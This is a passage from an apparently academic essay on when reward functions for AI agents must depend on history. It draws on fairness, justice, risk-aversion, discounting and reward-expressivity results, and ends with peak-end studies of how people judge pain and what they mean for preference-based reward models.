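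In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) instead cover every good regulator but drop the claim about what is inside it. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, the agent and its environment stay within a set of acceptable joint states forever. For each state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that may occur with it while regulation continues. They prove that the observer can treat each list as the agent's beliefs. As the agent acts and receives sensor readings, the lists change like the beliefs of a person who rules out possibilities and sometimes forgets things.

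For an assistant that serves open orders, the list for one value of its bit contains the situations with an open order, and the list for the other contains the rest. But the beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer would always have to attribute the same belief to it, that everything is within the acceptable set. The same is true of an assistant that always waits because its only objective is never to serve a surplus coffee. This version of the theorem therefore sets no minimum on an agent's memory. Virgo and colleagues also emphasise that the beliefs depend on the observer's choices, including what to count as the agent's goal.

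### Remembering for an objective that is not yet known

The games in Wentworth's theorem can stand for different objectives. If the system's state includes facts about the past, the argument applies directly to agents that are unsure what people want, though Wentworth does not discuss such agents.

Suppose an assistant must give the last cup of coffee to one of two colleagues, Ana or Ben. Their manager may want it to go to whoever asked first, whoever has had less coffee this week, or whoever made the last pot. Each objective alone requires one bit of memory, to record which person it favours. If all eight combinations of names can occur, and the manager will announce the objective only after the assistant's records are gone, the assistant must remember all three bits. With fewer, it would have to merge two combinations that differ on at least one objective. If the manager chose that objective,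 the assistant would give the coffee to the wrong person in one of the two cases.

The assistant needs the extra memory only because it will learn more about the objective before it acts. Suppose it gives the three objectives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and suppose each is equally likely to favour Ana or Ben, independently of the others. If the manager never announces a choice, the assistant should pick the person favoured by at least two objectives, which satisfies the manager 75% of the time. It needs to store only that person's name. If the manager announces a choice, an assistant that stored only that name still succeeds 75% of the time, while one that stored the name each objective favours always succeeds.

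An agent that expects to learn what people want must therefore keep every distinction that would change its action under some objective it still considers possible. With *k* independent yes-or-no distinctions, this takes *k* bits, or 2^*k* memory states. The agent needs less memory when objectives depend on the same facts. If the manager might instead care about who has had less coffee today or who has had less this week, one set of dated records would be enough for both.

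An agent that must make perfect decisions has to account for even very unlikely objectives. A more practical agent could weigh the space a fact takes up in memory against the chance of needing it. In the example, forgetting the name that goes with an objective of probability *v* lowers the success rate by *v*/2, because the assistant would have to guess between two people. That is 15 percentage points for an objective with a probability of 0.3 and half a point for one with a probability of 0.01.

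Forgetting is also harder to reverse than a change of mind about the objective. If the manager rules out "whoever made the last pot", the assistant no longer needs that name and can delete it. If the manager later reconsiders, the assistant can restore the objective to its list, but it can't recover the name unless somebody else kept a record. The same problem arises with objectives that were never on the list. If the manager decides that the cup should go to whoever stayed late the night before, an assistant that remembered exactly what the other three objectives required can only guess who that was.

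## Which human objectives depend on the past

An objective requires memory if it calls for different actions after two histories that leave the world looking the same. Memory is enough only if the objective scores each course of events by what happened in it, and scores a policy by its average over the courses of events it can produce. Objectives involving promises and debts meet this condition, but some other human objectives don't, and no record of the past is enough for them. An assistant that may later have to serve any of several objectives must guess which facts about the past people will care about.

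### Promises, debts and ownership

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross pointed out that several duties rest on earlier acts, including the duties to keep promises, make up for harm one has done and return kindnesses. Suppose an office assistant promises Ana the large meeting room on Friday, and Ben then asks for it. The room looks the same whether or not the assistant made the promise, so the assistant needs memory to know that it should turn Ben away. It has to remember what it promised, to whom, and whether Ana has since released it. If any subset of *k* possible promises can be open at once, this takes 2^*k* memory states, as with errands that can be done in any order. If a promise has a deadline, the assistant also has to know how much time is left.

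Remembering a debt takes less memory than remembering the events that led to it. Somebody who borrowed 50 dollars and repaid 20 owes the same as somebody who borrowed 30, so an agent that tracks only the balance can treat the two histories as the same. In whole dollars, a debt of at most 100 dollars has 101 possible values, and a debt without a limit has infinitely many. To repay the debt, an agent only has to remember the balance, but a lender who wants to know whether the borrower usually pays late needs more of the history.

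In his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick sorted theories of justice by whether they depend on the past. Under an end-state principle, the justice of a distribution depends only on who has what now, for example on how equal the shares are. Under a historical principle, it depends on how people got what they have. Nozick's best-known example starts from any distribution the reader considers just. A million people then each choose to pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. The result is unjust under a principle of equal shares but just under Nozick's own theory, because everyone paid voluntarily.

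An agent that follows an end-state principle needs no memory if it can see what everyone has. An agent that follows a historical principle does need memory, because it cannot tell a stolen bicycle from a gift by looking at it. To know who may use or sell each thing, it only needs a registry of rightful owners, which it can update after each transfer. With *n* people and *m* things, the registry has at most *n*^*m* possible contents. But the registry doesn't hold enough information if somebody discovers that a transfer long ago was a theft. Nozick's theory requires people to put such injustices right, and to work out who should own the bicycle now, the agent needs the chain of past transfers, which the registry doesn't record.

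### A coin toss that settles the matter

In 1989, the economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. When Benjamin loses the toss, he reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to Abigail, and asks her to toss again. Machina expects her to reply that he has had his chance.

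That reply requires memory. The treat and the children are the same after the toss as before it, so a mother who forgot each toss would keep tossing and never hand over the treat. She needs to remember only whether she has tossed and who won, which takes three memory states.

Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that if the mother tosses again whenever Benjamin loses the first toss, he gets the treat with probability ¾ overall and Abigail with probability ¼. They also mention another possible explanation, that Abigail owns the treat once she has won it. On both accounts, the mother's choice depends on what has already happened.

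Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a harder case, in which a decision maker can give a good to one person outright or, at a small cost, toss a coin between two others. After the toss, ignoring the result and giving the good to the first person would be more efficient because it avoids the cost. They argue that somebody who values equal chances should still follow the result, because breaking the plan would destroy a benefit that the other two had already received.

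Memory helps only if the toss is an event on the record. Suppose the mother instead picks a child at random in her head. The history then contains only the gift. If any history-dependent reward gives "Abigail gets the treat" a value of *V*ₐ and "Benjamin gets the treat" a value of *V*_b, then picking at random is worth

½*V*ₐ + ½*V*_b

This average cannot be higher than both values, so no such reward can make picking at random better than both certain gifts. When the toss is a separate event, the history "toss, heads, Abigail gets the treat" can have a higher value than "Abigail gets the treat", so a reward can make the toss better than both certain gifts.

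Many people do not act like Machina's mother. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) asked participants to divide ten blue lottery tickets between two households, one of which already held ten red tickets. One of the twenty tickets would win a prize. The most common pattern was to give all the blue tickets to the household with no tickets, which made the chances equal, but to split them equally after learning that the winning ticket was blue. Together, these two choices give the household with the red tickets a 75% chance of winning.

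About 40% of participants strictly preferred to commit in advance, and about 30% preferred to stay free to change the division. Those who tended to switch were more likely to want that freedom, which suggests that few of them saw switching as a mistake. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a simple rule of treating people equally at the moment of choice. An agent that follows this rule needs to know only which tickets can still win, while an agent that honours a toss must remember the result. Two people who both ask for a fair procedure may need agents with different summaries of the past.

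### Fairness over time

When shares are handed out over time, fairness also depends on when it is checked. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to send 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries. In one, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B gets 20,000 in each of the next two. In the other, both get 10,000 a month for four months. Both plans end with equal shares, but under the first, country B waits two months for its first dose. The international vaccine programme COVAX aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took earlier allocations as an input.

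Their framework has three parts. A status function *U* gives a number for each person after any history, such as how many doses they have received. A filter picks out the moments at which to check. An aggregation function *W* turns the results of all the checks into one score:

fairness of a history = *W*(*U*(*h*₁), *U*(*h*₂), …, *U*(*h*ₖ))

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₖ are the histories up to each check. Long-term fairness is checked only at the end, periodic fairness every *p* steps, and anytime fairness after every step. Bounded fairness is checked whenever some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses.

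The choice of checks changes how much a judge must remember. In the table, three children share doughnuts that arrive one a minute, and the judge rejects a history as soon as it can no longer pass.

| Notion | Example | Memory states for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | Eight each when all 24 doughnuts are gone | 730 |
| Bounded | Equal shares after every dozen doughnuts | 125 |
| Periodic | Equal shares every six minutes | 27 |
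| Anytime | Never more than one doughnut apart | 8 |

In the long-term case, each child can have had from zero to eight doughnuts, so the judge needs 9³, or 729, states, plus one for failure. If the judge checks after every dozen, it can reset the counts to zero each time it finds equal shares, so no count goes above four. In the anytime case, the judge needs to know only which children are one ahead. The strictest of these four objectives needs the least memory because it keeps the differences between the children's counts small.

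Acting takes even less memory. If every child is always there, a server can satisfy all four objectives by giving out doughnuts in a fixed rotation, and has to remember only whose turn it is.

The periodic example works because exactly one doughnut arrives each minute. If some minutes bring none, the judge also needs a clock that counts to *p*, as Alamdari and colleagues note. If the supply has no fixed end and the only requirement is that shares are equal whenever it stops, the judge has to track differences of any size, which no finite memory can do. The same is true of matching coffees to requests.

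Alamdari and colleagues prove a general version of this boundary. A finite memory is enough to determine everyone's status if and only if the status takes finitely many values and a finite automaton can recognise the histories that lead to each value. Unlimited counts fail this condition. However, an objective can need only finite memory even when the counts are unlimited. For example, the rule of never being more than one doughnut apart depends on who is ahead, not on the totals.

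To apply some ideas of fairness, an agent needs a record of past unfairness as well as the present shares. If only the worst moment matters, the agent must store the lowest fairness score so far. If unfairness in someone's favour can offset unfairness against them at another time, the agent needs a running total for each person. Alamdari and colleagues define a person's overall unfairness as their share minus the average share, added up over time. In the first vaccine plan, country A is 10,000, 20,000, 10,000 and 0 doses above the average at the end of successive months, so its total is 40,000 and country B's is −40,000. By this measure, country B is still due extra doses even though the present shares are equal.

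#### The doughnut and lending experiments

Alamdari and colleagues tested several kinds of memory in a simulated doughnut shop. The shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps, and each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8. The agent chooses who gets the doughnut, which goes to waste if that customer is away. The reward at each step is the sum over customers of log(doughnuts so far + 1), or zero if the agent wasted the doughnut. A customer's first doughnut raises this sum by 0.69 and their eleventh by 0.09, so the best choice is usually the customer who has had the fewest.

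All the learning agents used a neural-network version of Q-learning but had different summaries:

- every customer's count
- every count minus the smallest one
- every count, going back to zero whenever all of them are equal
- the contents of a recurrent network, which has to learn for itself what to keep

Another agent used a new method, FairQCM (Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories), which stores every count. Like Toro Icarte and colleagues' method for reward machines, it also trains on imagined cases after each real step. In FairQCM, these cases have different counts. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a table-based version eventually finds the best policy, under standard conditions on exploration and learning rates. The agent must choose the imagined counts before it sees the outcome of its action. If it added imagined cases only after winning a lottery, for example, it would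 overestimate the chance of winning.

Over ten runs of 1,000 episodes each, FairQCM reached higher fairness scores than the other learning agents. The recurrent network beat some of the agents with hand-designed memories and was quicker to learn not to waste doughnuts. FairQCM also performed better in a smaller version with three customers, 12 steps and no neural networks.

FairQCM stored the same counts as one of the agents it beat, so its advantage came from training, not from a better summary. It generated up to 32 imagined cases per step, but it also trained on batches of 2,048 cases, compared with 64 for the agents with hand-designed memories. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the imagined cases.

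Subtracting the smallest count discards information that this reward depends on. The resulting summary treats a customer's lead of one doughnut to none the same as a lead of eleven to ten, although the next doughnut changes the score by different amounts in the two cases. The same person should usually get the next doughnut in both cases, so the summary is closer to sufficient for choosing actions than for predicting the reward.

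In the second experiment, a bank grants one loan at each of 40 steps to one of four people, two from group A and two from group B. A person's credit score is their probability of repaying, which starts at 0.5 in group A and 0.9 in group B. It rises by 0.1 after a repayment and falls by 0.1 after a default, but stays between 0.2 and 0.9. The reward at each step is minus the difference between the two groups' loan totals so far, with penalties for lending to somebody who did not apply and for finishing with a profit margin below 10%. Here the fairness score depends only on this difference, so FairQCM stored only that. It again had the best fairness scores, and every method reached the profit target. A version in which credit scores changed by random amounts gave similar results.

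The designers chose to count loans. Since a default lowers a borrower's credit score, equal numbers of loans could still leave the members of group A worse off. An agent with a perfect count of loans would pursue equal numbers of loans, whatever happened to the borrowers.

### Caution about a total

Many people would take a guaranteed 5 dollars over an even chance of 11 dollars or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.50 on average. Economists usually model this caution with a concave utility function, which makes each extra dollar worth less than the one before. If somebody wants an agent to maximise the expected square root of its final total, the right choice depends on what the agent has already earned.

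| Earned so far | Value of a certain 5 | Value of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √5 = 2.24 | ½√11 + ½√0 = 1.66 | Certain 5 |
| 100 | √105 = 10.25 | ½√111 + ½√100 = 10.27 | Gamble |

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no Markov reward can express this kind of caution. Take two Markov rewards for the same states and actions, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, and let *G*₁ and *G*₂ be the discounted totals that they give to a course of events. If both rewards rank every course of events in the same way, then

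*G*₁ = *bG*₂ + *a*, with *b* above zero

So the total can only be changed by multiplying it by a constant and adding a constant. This rules out taking a square root or a logarithm, because both are nonlinear.

A running total solves the problem. If *x* is the total before a step and *x*′ the total after it, the designer can set the reward for the step to

√*x*′ − √*x*

When the agent adds up these rewards, everything cancels except the square root of the final total (assuming the total started at zero). With discounting, the agent also needs to know how many steps have passed, so that the designer can undo the discount on each difference. The memory is finite only if the total is limited and comes in fixed units, such as whole dollars.

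Some cautious agents can act well without remembering how much they have earned in total. Suppose the utility of a total *x* is −*e*^(−α*x*), where α sets the degree of caution, and there is no discounting. Money already earned then multiplies the utility of every option by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which option is best. Evaluating how well the agent did still requires the total, and Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out a Markov reward that gives this utility.

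### People who discount the future differently

A group can need memory even if none of its members does. The main example in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) is one person with two objectives, work and play, who does one or the other each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but the value of play falls by half with each day of delay, while the value of work falls by only a tenth. The person's overall objective is the sum of the two.

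| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. The next day, the same calculation gives the same answer, so the person plays again. They never start work, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Pitis assumes that the preferences of the group and of each member follow expected utility theory, that plans for tomorrow are ranked the same way today as they will be tomorrow, and that the group is indifferent between two plans whenever every member is. Under these and two more technical conditions, no Markov way of combining the preferences works for every set of discount rates, although one exists if all the rates are equal.

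The proof uses a pair of plans between which Alice is indifferent and Bob is not. The group's preference between these plans comes entirely from Bob, so the group has to discount at Bob's rate to stay consistent from one day to the next. Only Alice has a preference between another pair of plans, so the group also has to discount at her rate. The group therefore cannot stay consistent if the two rates differ.

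The solution is to let each objective's weight change over time. After every step, the agent multiplies the weight of objective *i* by

discount factor of objective *i* / discount factor of the group

If the group's factor is 0.9, the weight of work stays at 1 and the weight of play falls to 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, on the second day. Playing that day and working afterwards is then worth 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 3, or 2.98, which is less than the 3 from starting work at once, so the person starts work as planned.

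The agent can store one weight per objective instead of a full history. When the discount factors are constant, the weights depend only on how long ago the plan began, so a clock can replace them. The clock has no upper limit, but to act well, the person in the example needs to remember only whether the first day is over, which takes one bit.

Memory makes the person consistent by letting the first day's preferences control all later days. Pitis considers this a poor way to plan for the long term, especially if later days represent later generations. One remedy is to reset the weights every *N* steps. This also limits the clock to *N* values, but the person then plays once every *N* days. Another is to mix the stored weights with the current ones at each step, so that old preferences gradually lose influence.

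Pitis tried the second remedy in a version where the person slowly comes to value occasional play. When the stored weights made up 90% of the mixture, the person played once, worked for 14 days and then played every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this schedule was worth 3.11 out of a possible 3.20. When the stored weights made up none of the mixture, the person played for the first five days, and the value fell to 2.64.

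Neither the group's own discount factor nor the way to compare its preferences at different times has been settled. Pitis calls this a normative question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

### What memory cannot supply

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task more broadly, as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories (sequences of events of some fixed length). They prove that for each of these kinds, some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward that expresses them.

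A Markov reward can make any single deterministic, memoryless policy optimal. Skalse and Abate explain that the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly, because an agent in a complicated environment rarely finds the best one.

A reward can always express a trajectory ordering if the agent remembers the whole history, because the agent can then receive a single reward at the end that is larger for better trajectories. Some orderings require less memory. In an example from Abel and colleagues, the objective is to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal in under twenty. For this, the agent only needs to remember the step count and what it has reached.

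Memory also makes it possible to write a reward for some tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies. In one, a robot on a grid can start on any square and move in any of four directions, as long as it always moves in the same one. A Markov reward that made all four policies optimal would make every direction optimal on every square, so a zigzag would be optimal too. If the robot remembers its direction, the designer can subtract a point for each turn. In another task, the agent must take a different action in each of two states, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. For example, an office robot might have to fill one pot with coffee and the other with tea. The designer can reward this if the robot remembers what it put in the first pot.

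No reward can capture a third task, however much the agent remembers, because the task requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce exactly the same histories, so every reward gives them the same score. For example, an employer may want an assistant that would return a lost wallet, even though no wallet ever turns up.

Abel and colleagues checked how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the proportion rose as the policies within a set differed more. They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward for a known finite environment or show that none exists. A designer could use these to find out when the current state is not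 enough.

#### Averages over what might have happened

Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express a task with several rewards only if the task amounts to maximising a weighted sum of them. Except in trivial cases, it therefore cannot express improving whichever objective is doing worst, meeting as many thresholds as possible, or maximising one reward while keeping another above a limit. It also cannot express strict priority, where a second objective matters only when options tie on the first.

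Whether memory helps depends on exactly how the objective is defined. Suppose a manager wants to maximise the smaller of Ana's and Ben's coffee totals. If this means their totals in the week that actually happens, the agent only needs to remember running totals. Skalse and Abate instead define the task by each person's average total over all the weeks that could happen. Giving a single cup to Ana or Ben at random then scores one half, while giving it to either for certain scores zero. As with the mother who picks a child in her head, no reward based on histories can produce that ranking.

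Strict priority between two objectives is impossible to express for a different reason. It requires the smallest gain in the first objective to outweigh any gain in the second, and no single numerical score can rank all policies this way if policies can include random choices. In a finite environment, a very large weight on the first objective can still pick out the best policy.

#### What the agent could have done

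Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it depends on what is possible as well as on what happens. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point, which the agent can follow without ever going back.

Suppose a robot is told to stay able to return to where it started, then walks through a door and spends the day in the next room. In one building the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. If the robot never tries to go back, its history is the same in both buildings, but it has followed the instruction only in the first. No summary of that history can distinguish the two cases, so the robot needs to know how the building works. Memory can help indirectly, for instance if the robot remembers trying the same door last week.

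Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward in any one environment. A single reward is equivalent in all environments only if the task doesn't depend on what is possible. To write the instruction about returning as an ordinary reward, the designer would have to list every state from which the robot can get back. Skalse and Abate argue that modal tasks are still worth having. An agent that learned in an imperfect simulation may be safer if it avoids not only dangerous states but also states from which it could quickly get into danger.

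Some of the earlier objectives depend partly on what could have happened. Nozick's theory requires transfers to be voluntary, and whether a transfer is voluntary depends on which alternatives the person had and who removed the others. Two sales can look identical in a record of who gave what to whom even though one seller had no way to refuse.

### Adding the past to the state

A common reply to results like these is that a reward becomes Markov once the state includes enough of the past, as Gaon and Brafman point out. Every solution in this section works that way. Bradley and Stefánsson similarly note that a theorist can describe the mother's choice as depending on a past toss, or count the chances she gave as part of the outcome. Skalse and Abate observe that in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the state already identifies the history, so a Markov reward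 can express any degree of caution about the total.

They also object that a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write such a reward, and that the same reward would lead to different behaviour in other environments. Adding the whole past is rarely practical either. With ten states and four actions, a sequence of 20 items, each a state or an action, can take up to 14^20 forms, or about 8 × 10^22. Abel and colleagues cite this kind of growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards instead of rewards on arbitrary histories.

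Under this reply, somebody still has to choose what to add. Storing everything does not avoid the choice, because somebody must then write a reward that picks out the relevant events from the record. The bank's designers had to decide whether to count loans or defaults, and Pitis's group has to decide which day its plan began. These are decisions about what people value, and the mathematics of Markov rewards does not settle them.

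The table gives the smallest summary that a judge needs in addition to what is visible now. An agent that only has to act well may need less.

| Objective | Smallest summary | Finite? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep promises | Which are open, and any time left | Yes, for a fixed list and limited deadlines |
| Repay debts | Balance owed to each person | Only if debts have a limit |
| End-state justice | None, if holdings are visible | Yes |
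| Historical justice | Rightful owner of each thing | Yes, unless old transfers can be reopened |
| Honour a coin toss | Whether it happened and who won | Yes |
| Equal shares at an unknown end | Differences between shares | No |
| Equal shares at regular checks | Shares since the last check, and time to the next | Yes, if supply per period is limited |
| Shares never more than one apart | Who is ahead | Yes |
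| Caution about a total | Running total, plus elapsed time with discounting | Only if both have a limit |
| Combined objectives with different discount rates | One weight per objective, or a clock | Only with resets or rounding |
| Always move in the same direction | The direction | Yes |
| Raise the lower of two averages over possible runs | No record of one run is enough | – |
| Stay able to return | No record of events is enough without knowledge of the environment | – |
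| Be ready to act well in a situation that never arises | No record is enough | – |

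## How people judge a sequence of events

The table above covers objectives that somebody has already stated, but a designer often has only people's judgements to work from, such as a patient's rating of a treatment or a viewer's choice between two clips of a robot. Psychologists have studied how such judgements depend on the events being judged since the early 1990s. Their best-known findings are that people rate a past episode largely by its most intense moment and its last moment (the peak-end rule), and that the episode's length hardly affects the rating (duration neglect).

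### The cold-water study

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students each held a hand in painfully cold water in two trials, using a different hand each time. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds, then continued for 30 more while the water warmed by about one degree. The students rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. It was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by an average of 2.7 points during the extra 30 seconds, which were still unpleasant.

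The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one, although it contained all the pain of the short trial and more. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without the running reports, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

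Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little to do with their choices. Choice correlated only 0.16 with judged length, compared with 0.80 with remembered discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people retain information about duration but fail to use it. The summary people use to make a judgement can therefore contain much less than they remember.

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed people short films without a plot, from penguins at play to an amputation, each in two versions, one three times as long as the other. Viewers' strongest and final feelings during a film predicted their overall rating of it well, and the film's length did not improve the prediction. In an experiment by Varey and Kahneman, people read a series of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much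 less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, even though it added five more minutes of discomfort.

### Memories of colonoscopies

In Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having shock-wave treatment for kidney stones reported their pain during the procedure and judged the total pain afterwards. These judgements correlated with the worst pain and the pain of the last three minutes. Patients did not remember long procedures as particularly bad, even though the colonoscopies lasted from 4 minutes to more than an hour.

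A randomised trial of 682 patients then tested whether a milder ending would change their memories of the procedure (*Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003). For about half of them, doctors left the tip of the colonoscope resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes than the other patients (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and later rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9).

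The effect on behaviour was less certain. Over about five years, 53% of the patients with the milder ending came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings.

The trial is also weaker evidence than the cold-water study that people prefer more pain to less, because its two groups probably suffered about the same amount in total. On average, the modified procedure took only about a minute longer, and average pain was slightly lower. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 97 for the modified procedure and 99 for the ordinary one.

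### Peaks and endings, or averages

These results show that people do not add up discomfort over time, but many of the results fit an averaging rule equally well. A person who judges an episode by its average discomfort would also prefer a longer episode with a milder ending, because the extra minutes lower the average. The table compares three rules on Varey and Kahneman's two series and on a third with the same ratings in reverse order. Lower numbers are better.

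| Discomfort ratings | Total | Average | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 8, 5, 2 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

The second series is worse than the first only when judged by its total. Distinguishing the other two rules requires changing the order of events, as in the third series.

In the colonoscopy trial, patients' ratings correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44), the final pain (0.33) or duration (0.10). A meta-analysis of 174 results, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and overall ratings. This is a large effect, but the average of the whole experience predicted the ratings about as well. Duration had almost no effect. The evidence that people neglect duration is thus stronger than the evidence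 that peaks and endings matter more than other moments.

Some experiments have also found no peak-end effect. An earlier study had found that people were less satisfied with a very desirable gift followed by a less desirable one than with the first gift alone. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (Mah, 2019) reports three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97 that tried to reproduce this effect and did not find it in any age group.

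*If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies on everyday life. Over four weeks, 1,889 people in Germany and Poland reported several times a day how happy they felt, and afterwards gave an overall judgement. The average of a person's reports explained 45.7% of the variation in answers to "In general, I feel happy". Adding the happiest and the last report raised this to 48.1%. When the researchers asked people to estimate their average report, the happiest and last reports had no significant effect, but the happiest day and the happiest week did. The wording of a question therefore partly determines which summary of the past people use to answer it.

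Many people also prefer experiences that improve to ones that get worse. Kahneman and colleagues note that Varey and Kahneman's participants were highly sensitive to the trend in discomfort, and that other researchers had found the speed of improvement or decline matters too. Part of this preference could come from caring about endings, since an improving series ends well. Alaybek and colleagues found that the trend predicted ratings less well than the peak and end did. In the happiness study, Scharbert and colleagues found that adding each person's trend over the four weeks did not significantly improve predictions that already included the peak and end.

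### What each kind of judge has to remember

Suppose a patient gives a whole-number pain rating from 0 to 10 every minute for up to 69 minutes. A judge who follows the peak-end rule only has to remember the worst rating so far and the latest one. The latest can't exceed the worst, so there are 66 possible combinations, however long the procedure lasts. A judge of total pain needs a running sum, which can take 691 values here and has no upper limit if the procedure can go on indefinitely. A judge of average pain needs both the sum and the number of ratings, which makes about 24,000 combinations. Judging the trend as well, for example by fitting a straight line through the ratings, requires tracking how the pain was spread over time.

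The order changes for an agent that only has to act well. Suppose a robot carries out a painful procedure and can finish it in two ways, one with pain ratings of 7 and then 1, the other with 5, 5 and then 2.

| Worst rating so far | Peak-end score, finishing 7, 1 | Peak-end score, finishing 5, 5, 2 | Better by peak-end | Better by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.5 | 5 | 7, 1 | 7, 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 5, 5, 2 | 7, 1 |

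To minimise total pain, the robot should always choose the first ending, which adds 8 points instead of 12. Earlier events can't change this choice, so the robot doesn't need to remember any ratings. To get the best peak-end score, it has to remember the worst moment, because once the patient has suffered an 8, a 7 doesn't worsen the score. Minimising the average can also require memory if the robot controls when the procedure ends, because an extra minute at 4 lowers the average only if the average so far is above 4.

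### Ratings as the objective, or as evidence of it

A robot that learned to produce the best peak-end ratings would sometimes prolong a patient's pain to give it a milder ending. Whether this would be a success depends on whether the rating is the patient's objective or only evidence of it.

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long trial a mistake. None of their participants mentioned an advantage of the long trial that would offset the extra pain, and on average they wrongly remembered it as less uncomfortable overall. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that anyone who had just finished 60 seconds in the water would choose 30 more over a dry towel. Their view rests on temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding moments of pain can only make an episode worse, which Fredrickson and Kahneman say "has the force of a logical principle". On this view, ratings are faulty evidence,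 and an agent should pay attention to what people feel at each moment.

One reason to take the ratings more seriously is that people live with their memories and use them to make decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues argue that doctors sometimes have reason to improve a patient's memory of a procedure, either because the memory affects later decisions or because it is unpleasant in itself. A patient who avoids a second colonoscopy because of a bad memory may have a cancer that goes undetected. However, this argument treats a better memory as one benefit among others, not the rating as the whole objective. A doctor would still have to weigh that benefit against the added pain.

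Patients' own choices do not settle the matter either. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, but that most who had been through both versions would choose the longer one again. The second choice is based on experience, which people usually consider better than a description, but also on a faulty evaluation. They write that there may be no straightforward answer to which preference has authority. *More pain or less?* (1996), by the philosopher John Broome, asks whether doctors should prolong pain when their patients will then judge the whole episode less bad.

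Much of this dispute depends on what people would say if shown their own duration neglect. The cold-water study offers only a hint. One student, after comparing the lengths of the trials, muttered that the choice didn't seem to make much sense. The researchers explained the design to everyone at the end but do not report asking whether anyone wanted to choose again. Their remarks about the towel and patients' consent are also predictions.

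A preference for improving sequences is easier to defend than duration neglect. Somebody who prefers pain levels of 8, 5, 2 to 2, 5, 8 isn't choosing more pain, so the preference doesn't violate temporal monotonicity. It may reflect a considered view about how an experience or a life should go. If so, an agent that only minimised total pain would be pursuing a proxy. We can't tell from a rating alone whether somebody holds this view or just remembers endings best.

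An agent that may later learn which of these objectives counts can prepare for any of them by storing just four numbers: the total, the number of ratings, the worst rating and the latest rating. If it stores only what it needs to predict patients' overall ratings, it may be unable to work out how much pain they were in.

### Reward models fitted to human comparisons

In preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a program fits a reward function, called a reward model, to their choices. The agent then learns to earn as much of this reward as possible. The usual method gives each step of a clip a Markov reward, adds these up to get a total *R*, and assumes that

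P(person prefers clip A to clip B) = *e*^*R*(A) / (*e*^*R*(A) + *e*^*R*(B))

This treats the person as a judge of totals. *PrefO2O* (2026) still uses this formula, as did most earlier work.

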